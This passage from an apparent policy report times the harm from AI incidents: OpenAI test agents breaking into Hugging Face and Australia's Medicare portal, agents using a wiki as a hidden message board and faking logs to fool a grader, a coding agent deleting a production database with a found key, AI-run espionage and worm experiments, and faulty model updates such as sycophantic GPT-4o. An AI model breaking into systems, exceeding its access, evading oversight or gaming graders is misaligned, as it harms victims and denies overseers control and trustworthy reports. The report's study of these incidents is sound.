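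The account of how staff responded to each signal comes only from OpenAI. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation process and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

### Why the accounts differ

News reports and official accounts give the incident several different lengths. Most of them are correct, but they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
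|---|---|---|---|
| Activity inside Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | July 13, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| All actions that Hugging Face could recover | July 9, 02:28 | July 13, 14:14 | 4.5 days |
| From renewed internet access to the end of the break-in | July 8, 00:06 | July 13, 14:14 | 5.6 days |
| From renewed internet access until OpenAI began stopping the runs | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 17:37 | 11.7 days |
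| From the first internet access through the shared system until OpenAI began stopping the runs | May 26, 18:24 | July 19, 17:37 | 54 days |

Hugging Face's figure of four and a half days starts on July 9 because its investigators recovered logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. They could not see what happened inside OpenAI before then. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company at first confused the two shorter figures and later corrected its wording. Dubach argues that the difference matters because the duration determines which logs investigators need and which controls were active at each point.

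The first harmful action came even earlier, in May, if any unauthorized use of an account counts as harm. On May 13, an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file, and on May 26 other agents used such credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no link between the May 26 activity and the July break-in.

The counts of agents differ for a similar reason. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. As the target, Hugging Face described "an autonomous AI agent" and a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Its figure of about 17,600 counts recovered actions, not agents, so the figure to use for the size of the attack is about 700 agents.

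METR also found that at around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. So the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. These two events cut the attack short at 2.4 days, and the record doesn't show how long it would otherwise have lasted or how much more damage it would have done.

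An account's publication date also matters. At the end of July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could compare the victim's detailed reconstruction with only a short list from the developer. OpenAI's 37-page report and METR's 91-page report came out on August 26 (Fortune, 2026), 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure. A timeline built in July would have included almost nothing about the signals from May and June.

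### A breach that took an hour and surfaced after months

The agents at Hugging Face took days to cause harm, while an OpenAI agent in Australia took about an hour. The authorities first heard of the Australian incident almost three months later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages from the Australian parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server, but the company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient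 records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The gaps are:

- up to 54 days from the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it
- at least 29 days from that record to the email
- 35 and a half hours from the email until the agency's security team began to assess it, during a daily check of the inbox
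- another four days until the agency had confirmed that the vulnerability was real
- nine days from the email until the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI wrote its record by August 12 at the latest. Someone may have noticed the breach earlier, which would mean that detection was faster and the silence afterward was longer.

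EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) attributes the date of June 18 to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Both June 18 and June 19 can be right, since 4 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra was 18:00 on June 18 in UTC. A one-day error matters little in a gap of 83 days, but it could determine whether a company has met a 24-hour deadline.

The time to harm here was an hour or less, at least for the access itself. OpenAI's monitoring at the time evidently missed the agent, since only a retrospective review found it. When the government disclosed the breach in late September, its extent was still uncertain. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

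### Destruction in seconds

An agent that already has access to a system can do damage much faster than one that has to break in. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, published an account of how a coding agent had deleted his company's production database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. To get around the problem, it deleted a storage volume using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live customer data, and the hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups in the same place.

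Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could reach was three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

Most of the usual stages take little or no time in a case like this. Attribution was easy because Crane's own company was running the agent and could ask it what it had done. Containment was impossible because the agent finished before anyone could have stopped it. Only recovery took any time, and it depended on whether a copy of the data still existed. If the data had been permanently lost, the full time to harm would have been nine seconds. Because Railway could restore it, much of the harm came from the disruption to PocketOS and its customers in the meantime, which lasted far longer than the deletion.

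That suggests recording, for destructive acts, both the time until the data is gone and the time until people can work again. Nobody outside the company can do anything about the data loss. A warning about the outage could still help other customers with the same setup, who might move their backups before it happens to them.

### How typical these cases are

These times range from nine seconds to about two days, and averaging them or calling one of them normal would be unsound. Dubach points out that one unusual test of a highly capable model with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will behave this way. OpenAI's follow-up supports his point, since the company found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop by a factor of more than 100 when it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This is the company's own result,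 and it concerns how often agents misbehave, so it doesn't show that an agent that does misbehave in a commercial product will cause harm more slowly.

The rate of such incidents is also unknown. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, but nobody knows how many other cases the review missed or how many smaller ones the company left out.

Public cases are also a skewed sample, because someone has to notice an incident and then disclose it. Hugging Face had good detection and chose to publish within days. A less capable victim might never have learned that an agent had been in its systems, and a company that stops an agent within a minute has little reason to tell anyone. The published delays therefore leave out both the best and the worst cases, and it isn't obvious whether that raises or lowers the average.

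Even conspicuous behavior can go on for a long time before outsiders identify it. On the German programming wiki mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents used the pages as a private message board for roughly two months and made more than 15,000 edits, according to independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026). About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by pointing the others to a backup page. The researchers' report came out in September. Agents that tried harder to hide or picked less revealing names could have stayed longer.

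The records may also be incomplete. The agents faked parts of their logs to fool an automated grader that they thought would read them. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Every example it saw was a small, obvious experiment, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted much. Many transcripts also have gaps from ordinary causes, such as restarts that wiped recent activity, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions in them. METR used AI agents for most of the reading because there was so much material, and its investigators sometimes took a while to catch their mistakes.

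The times of the first exposure and the first command in the Hugging Face timeline come from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could compare the agents' recovered logs with its own server records, which provides an outside check. The Medicare breach has no comparable public check on what happened between June 19 and August 12, and the only account of those weeks comes from the company that had to explain the delay.

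## Time the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks

No one told the agents at Hugging Face to break in, but in most AI-enabled cyberattacks a person chooses the target and uses AI to attack it faster. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 published cases from January 2023 to mid-November 2026. AI only assisted a human in 197 of them, ran the attack semi-autonomously in 67, and ran it on its own in 25. Semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks together rose from 13 of 80 cases in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. The database counts published reports, so part of the increase could come from investigators looking harder for AI.

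Security companies publish many statistics on the speed of attacks. Each covers a single step of an attack, so none measures the time to harm.

### What the speed statistics measure

One measure of attackers' speed is the time from the publication of a software flaw to its first exploitation, when an attacker first uses it against a real victim. Google's threat researchers instead measure from the release of a patch (the software maker's fix) to the first exploitation. Their average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and they estimate −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch was released. Because this is a mean, a few flaws that spies used secretly for months could pull it well below zero, even if attackers exploited most of the others after the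 patch.

Rapid7 (2026) uses a median, which is less sensitive to such outliers. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The first attack usually comes before the listing. Neither figure includes the many flaws that nobody exploits. Poireault (2026) reported in July that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws that AI had found.

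Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first access to a network to their spread inside it. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures a different interval: the time between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to a second group. The median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The drop therefore reflects closer cooperation between criminals, and the 22 seconds is not the length of an attack.

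Good figures on the time from first access to data theft are harder to find. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that theft began within four minutes in the most extreme case CrowdStrike saw. *E81*, a secondhand summary of industry findings, reports that the fastest quarter of attacks reached data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285. The other three quarters took longer, so 72 minutes isn't typical.

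The last interval, from intrusion to detection, is far longer. Mandiant calls it dwell time, and its median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days.

| Interval | Typical figure | Extreme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch release to first exploitation | Mean of −7 days (estimate) | | Google, via Help Net Security |
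| Publication of a flaw to CISA's list | Median of 5.0 days | | Rapid7 |
| First access to spread inside the network | Mean of 29 minutes | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to start of data theft | No median; 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | 4 minutes | *E81*; CrowdStrike, via SecurityBrief US |
| Intrusion to detection | Median of 14 days; 122 for espionage and North Korean IT workers | Nearly 400 days | Mandiant |

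Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Rapid7 all sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in attacks sounding fast. Their samples are also skewed. For example, Mandiant (2026) bases its figures on targeted attacks its consultants investigated in 2025, which leaves out victims who never noticed an attack or never called Mandiant.

These are the latest annual figures, but they mostly describe attacks by people. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures. AI has probably shortened these times since then, so they are best used as a baseline when setting a deadline for AI incidents.

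The gap between the two ends of the table matters most for reporting. A criminal typically spreads through a network in half an hour, and the victim typically notices two weeks later. A report filed 72 hours after detection arrives on day 17, and one filed 15 days after detection arrives on day 29. By then, the first victim's data has probably been gone for weeks.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

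Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which AI did most of the work. In mid-September 2025, the company detected that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for cyberattacks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

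The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take.

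Anthropic gives example timings for two parts of the work. Finding a weakness and getting in took 1 to 4 hours of Claude's time and 2 to 10 minutes of a person's. Extracting and sorting a database took 2 to 6 hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's. Together they took about 3 to 10.5 hours per victim. Anthropic gives no times for the steps in between, which were searching for passwords and moving through the network. If the operators approved each step promptly, the time to harm for one victim could easily have been under a day.

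During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public about the campaign in November, about two months after detecting it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took or how many victims an earlier warning could have spared.

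A report after 72 hours would have gone out less than a third of the way through the investigation, while one after 15 days could have included all the findings. The three state laws would probably not have required either report, even if all had been in force, because this kind of spying falls below their thresholds.

Anthropic was in a very different position from OpenAI in July 2026. It could see the attackers' instructions to Claude on its own platform, so it knew at once whose model was involved, and it may have known about some intrusions before the victims did. A developer's warning could therefore be valuable. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the first evidence of an intrusion came from outside the victim's organization.

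Claude's errors also slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it hasn't done much to stop the method from spreading. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported the same way of working among every class of attacker the company had investigated, including lone individuals.

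### Attacks from 2026 with better timings

The most precisely timed case is an attack on PaperCut, print management software that schools and offices use. Ezra and Zhang (2026) relay the findings of the security company GreyNoise in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay in a venture capital firm's newsletter. On August 31, 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote their own attack code, tested it in a lab they had built, and broke into the first victim in under 4 hours. When the main campaign started the next morning, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

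No report could have helped anyone during those 26 seconds. The warning that mattered was the publication of the flaws four days before, and organizations that acted on it in time were presumably safe. The first break-in offered a second chance, since several hours passed before the main launch, but only if the victim noticed it that evening and knew whom to tell. A developer's report would have been unlikely in any case, because the attacker used a cheap model with published weights. (The attacker didn't fully control the agents, which ignored a list of 28 countries they had been told to avoid.)

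Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw before it is officially disclosed. Seven weeks after the PaperCut attack, information about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was ready and four days before the official disclosure.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which AI agents mapped a company's network, collected passwords from its source code and took over its administrative accounts in less than 10 hours. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, responded to the attack and thinks human operators would have needed about two weeks. That is a speedup of more than 30 times by the calendar, but only about 8 times if the two weeks mean 80 working hours, because part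 of the advantage is that agents can work around the clock. The agents also tried to plant back doors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but an ordinary rule restricting changes to those files stopped them.

Other timings from 2026 fall in the same range:

- Criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours, according to Anthropic's 2026 report.
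- Attackers using a team of AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, as SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports.
- Attackers at an internet provider planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes and accessed subscriber records, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence that this attack was fully autonomous, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Microsoft* (2026) notes.

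A few hours therefore seems a fair working estimate of the time to harm in a single AI-assisted intrusion, with minutes as the extreme. The estimate is rough because companies tend to publish the cases that were impressively fast, and many others have no public timeline. For example, The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, but its summary doesn't say how long they took.

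### Programs that spread by themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. The fastest on record is Slammer, which spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within 10 minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 in all. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine outages.

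Slammer spread so fast because the whole program fit into a single packet of data, which each infected machine sent to random addresses without waiting for a reply. A worm that has to examine its targets probably could not spread faster, so Slammer serves as a historical upper bound on speed.

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) calculated how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm. In its simulations of Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes, defenders had to block the addresses of infected machines within about 20 minutes or filter out the worm's own code within about two hours. Both results assume that networks everywhere take part, which they wouldn't. If the limits shrink in proportion to the doubling time, Slammer would have left about 5 seconds for blocking addresses and 28 seconds for filtering. Only automated defenses could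 react that fast, and no reporting law could help them do so.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and its partner institutions built and released on an isolated test network of 33 machines. Whereas Slammer relied on one flaw, this worm uses a language model to look for whatever weakness each machine has and devise an attack on it. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the worm can run it on machines it has taken over, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

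The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with no human involvement after the start. On average, the worm gained administrator-level access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher percentage matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified.) The worm also read published advisories to attack flaws that had become public after the model's training ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

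The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The infection spread at a steady rate at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. At that pace, the worm would have held about 10 machines after 72 hours, roughly half of what it held after seven days. A notice sent three days after the first infection could therefore still have protected the other half, but only if somebody had detected the worm almost immediately.

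The test setup limits what these numbers can predict. Some of its features made the worm's job easier:

- Every machine had at least one planted weakness.
- Every machine could reach every other machine.
- The network had no antivirus software or active defenses.
- The worm's copies drew on a shared pool of processors, which Guan and colleagues say may have made the spread look faster than it would otherwise be.

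Other features suggest the opposite. The researchers used a model from 2025, and only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most of the failures came from errors in its code, and a newer model would make fewer errors. The researchers expect the spread to speed up as models and hardware improve. They used only 33 machines, so they couldn't observe how a large outbreak would grow.

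*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers deliberately gave it no means of concealment. The paper also notes that ordinary measures still stop the spread, including patching, isolating infected machines, dividing networks into zones and canceling stolen passwords. People need time to carry out these measures, and they would have days with a worm like this one, whereas they had no time with Slammer.

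### Fast intrusions and long campaigns

The same attackers can be fast against each victim and still be active for weeks. The criminals who took over a cloud environment in three hours belonged to a loose collective, and one of its members used an AI access key stolen from a victim for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. If the key's owner had received a warning on the first day, canceling the key would have removed about 20 days of that activity. A warning after 15 days would still have removed six. (The attackers might have found another key, of course.)

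Another group in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. If the attacks were evenly spaced, one began roughly every three hours. A warning 24 hours after the first attack would have come before 22 or 23 of them, and one after 72 hours before 7 or 8, so the earlier warning could have reached about 15 more companies in time. A warning after 15 days would have come after all the attacks.

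Attacks through suppliers work similarly. The same criminal collective broke into one software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. If warned quickly enough, those customers could have changed their passwords and canceled access tokens before the criminals used them.

Warnings about a software flaw stay useful for even longer. Organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). PaperCut's attackers needed four days. Most organizations that take months to patch are exposed for nearly all of that time, and some might patch sooner if they learned that AI agents were working through a list of targets.

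Such warnings can also help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who used his own AI agents to find a way to exploit an unpatched flaw, knowing only roughly what the flaw was. A public notice that describes a weakness before a fix exists could therefore cause the next attack. It seems safer to send the details privately to the people who can fix the flaw, and to tell everyone else only what to switch off or disconnect in the meantime.

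Espionage leaves the most time for a warning because spies want to stay in the systems they break into. Anthropic found signs that the group behind the 2025 campaign had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. The median time before detection in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, so the intruders may well still be inside even if a report takes several weeks to reach the victim.

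## Time the harm from faulty model updates

A developer can also cause harm by releasing an update that behaves worse than the previous version. The developer can usually end the problem itself by restoring the old version. But an update to a popular chatbot can expose millions of people to a fault within hours, and some of the resulting injuries may take weeks to appear.

### How an update reaches users

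A developer can retrain a chatbot's model, which changes the weights. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, or change the software around the model, such as filters that block certain requests.

Companies usually test new weights the most. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says new versions of ChatGPT normally go through automated tests, long conversations with experienced staff, safety checks, and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Companies can change a model's instructions with much less review. In February 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed this after users pointed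 it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

A staged release goes to a small group first and expands if nothing goes wrong, while an immediate release goes to everyone at once. Companies can also stage a release by subscription plan. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, free and Go users had to wait until June for some personalization features, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

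A rollback restores the earlier version. Changing a system prompt back is quick, but restoring old weights across a large service can take a day. If the developer has published the weights, it can't roll back the copies on other people's computers.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

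OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. That day, someone complained on X that the model felt "very yes-man like", and chief executive Sam Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to soften the effect and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

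The fault was therefore live for about five days, or between three and four if Sunday's change to the system prompt counts as containment. A 72-hour reporting window starting with Friday's complaint would have ended on Monday, the day the rollback began. A report would have made little difference, because the problem was already public and no authority could have restored the old model faster than OpenAI did.

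Some of OpenAI's testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was badly suited to catching it because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on the same ratings.

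OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release. In September 2026, it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). Blocking a release prevents public exposure to a faulty model, but only if the tests catch the fault.

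### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, so a fault also reaches users who never asked it anything. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, a code change added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the change, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Even if a 24-hour reporting deadline had started running when the change went live, a report could have met it and still arrived after the shutdown.

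The figure of 16 hours depends on xAI's explanation of the cause. Czopek links the posts to other instructions that xAI had added over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If those contributed, part of the fault had been live for days. The end time is also slightly uncertain. Grok's account was still posting about the cleanup at around 4 p.m. Pacific, though xAI's staff may have written that post.

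Disabling Grok stopped new posts, and xAI could delete old ones, but users had already taken screenshots.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-timed case from 2026 shows how long a less conspicuous fault can last. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, none of which touched the model's weights:

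- On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained that it had become less intelligent.
- On March 26, it tried to save computing costs by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had done things.
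- On April 16, it told the model to keep its answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

At least one of these faults was live on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look random. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change hid it from most of the staff who tried to reproduce it. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic now promises a trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

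An outage is much easier to notice than excessive flattery, which produces no error message. Users see an outage's error messages at once, and a developer can count the errors automatically. On July 25, 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT for 51 minutes and then for another 34, according to OpenAI (2026), and all services had recovered three hours after the first errors.

### CrowdStrike in July 2024

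The CrowdStrike outage did not involve an AI model, but it shows how much damage a faulty update can do before anyone can withdraw it. CrowdStrike released new versions of its security software to customers' computers in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released files describing new threats much faster and without those stages. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released a faulty file of this kind that its automated checker had wrongly approved. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

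By then, the file had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, as The Stack reported, an average of about 109,000 a minute. The outage grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*. Withdrawing the file did not restart the crashed machines, and technicians had to repair many by hand. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That recovery took almost 11 days, roughly 200 times as long as the faulty file was available.

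CrowdStrike has since promised to stagger these updates, but the pressure to release fixes quickly has probably grown. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that IT teams have caused some outages by rushing out patches for security flaws discovered by AI.

| Fault | Release | First known sign | Decision to act | Withdrawal | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | Testers' doubts before release; public complaint by April 25 | April 27 | April 29 | About 5 days |
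| Grok, outdated instructions | July 7, 2025, 23:00 Pacific | Morning of July 8 | July 8, by about 15:00 | July 8, about 15:00 | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | Soon after release | By April 7 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | No date published | By April 10 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code, short answers | April 16, 2026 | No date published | By April 20 | April 20 | 4 days |
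| CrowdStrike, faulty file | July 19, 2024, 04:09 UTC | No time published | By 05:27 | 05:27 | 78 minutes |

### How many people a release reaches

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 2026 it had more than 900 million, as ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports. A rough estimate of exposure assumes that each of them turns up once a week, at a random hour. A week has 168 hours, so:

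people reached = weekly users × share of users who get the update × hours live ÷ 168

With 900 million weekly users, this gives:

| Share of users who get the update | People reached per hour | Rollback at 6 hours | Rollback at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54,000 | 320,000 | 3.9 million |
| 10% | 540,000 | 3.2 million | 39 million |
| 100% | 5.4 million | 32 million | 386 million |

An update released to 1% of users for three days reaches fewer people than a full release does in one hour. Releasing updates in stages therefore limits exposure far more than any plausible improvement in reporting speed would.

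The estimates are probably low, since many people use ChatGPT more than once a week and would encounter the fault sooner. If everyone used it once a day, a full release would reach 225 million people in 6 hours and all 900 million in 24 hours. If everyone used it once a week, the GPT-4o update would have reached about 140 million people, out of the smaller user base of 2025, in the roughly two days between the end of the release and Sunday night's change.

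A drawback of small stages is that they also produce few complaints. Suppose that one exposed user in 100,000 is seriously harmed (an invented rate). A 1% release would then harm about 3 people in 6 hours and 39 in 72 hours. The developer could easily miss 39 cases among the conversations of almost 4 million people, conclude that the update was safe and release it to everyone. The full release would harm about 3,900 people in 72 hours.

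### Fast and slow injuries

Exposure and injury sometimes happen at the same time. On December 31, 2025, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and X users began asking Grok to undress people in photos. Over the next nine days, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women, or about 8,300 an hour.

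This was a badly restricted feature rather than a faulty update, but it is the one case here in which a report after 72 hours might have prevented a lot of harm. If Grok produced those images at an even pace, 1.2 million were still to come, and an authority with the power to order the feature off could have stopped them. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that it announced wider restrictions on January 14. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by January 13–14, although Grok's own app and website still produced explicit images.

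Psychological harm from a chatbot is likely to build more slowly. In one experiment, the sycophantic GPT-4o applauded acute psychotic episodes, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. A user encouraged this way might act on it days later, or only after many similar conversations. A relative or doctor would then have to suspect the chatbot, and OpenAI would have to work out which version the person had been using in a week when it changed the model's behavior three times. People who enjoy flattery also have little reason to complain about it. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Nobody seems to have measured how long these harms take to surface, so a delay of weeks is only a plausible guess.

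A small loss of accuracy is also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a coding agent used to fail on 20% of tasks and now fails on 23%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would require about 2,900 tasks from each version. A programmer who gives the agent ten tasks a day would need more than nine months to collect that many from the new version alone. The developer sees enough tasks to find the difference within a day, but only if it can tell automatically whether each one succeeded.

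### What the laws would cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws probably would not have required a report on any of these events, even if the laws had been in force. A faulty update involves no stolen weights, and a model that behaves badly because its developer changed it is presumably still under the developer's control. Even an AI update that caused a CrowdStrike-sized outage and more than $1 billion in damage would probably not have to be reported, because an ordinary bug is not a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control.

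EU law is broader. If an AI update caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, shutting down hospitals and airports, it could count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption was irreversible. CrowdStrike's customers recovered. The GPT-4o update would count only if it was linked to serious harm to someone's health, and establishing that link might take months. Claude Code's decline would count only if it led to something like serious property damage. It is less clear whether Grok's July posts would count. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) classifies them as an AI incident that violated human rights, but that classification creates no duty to report.

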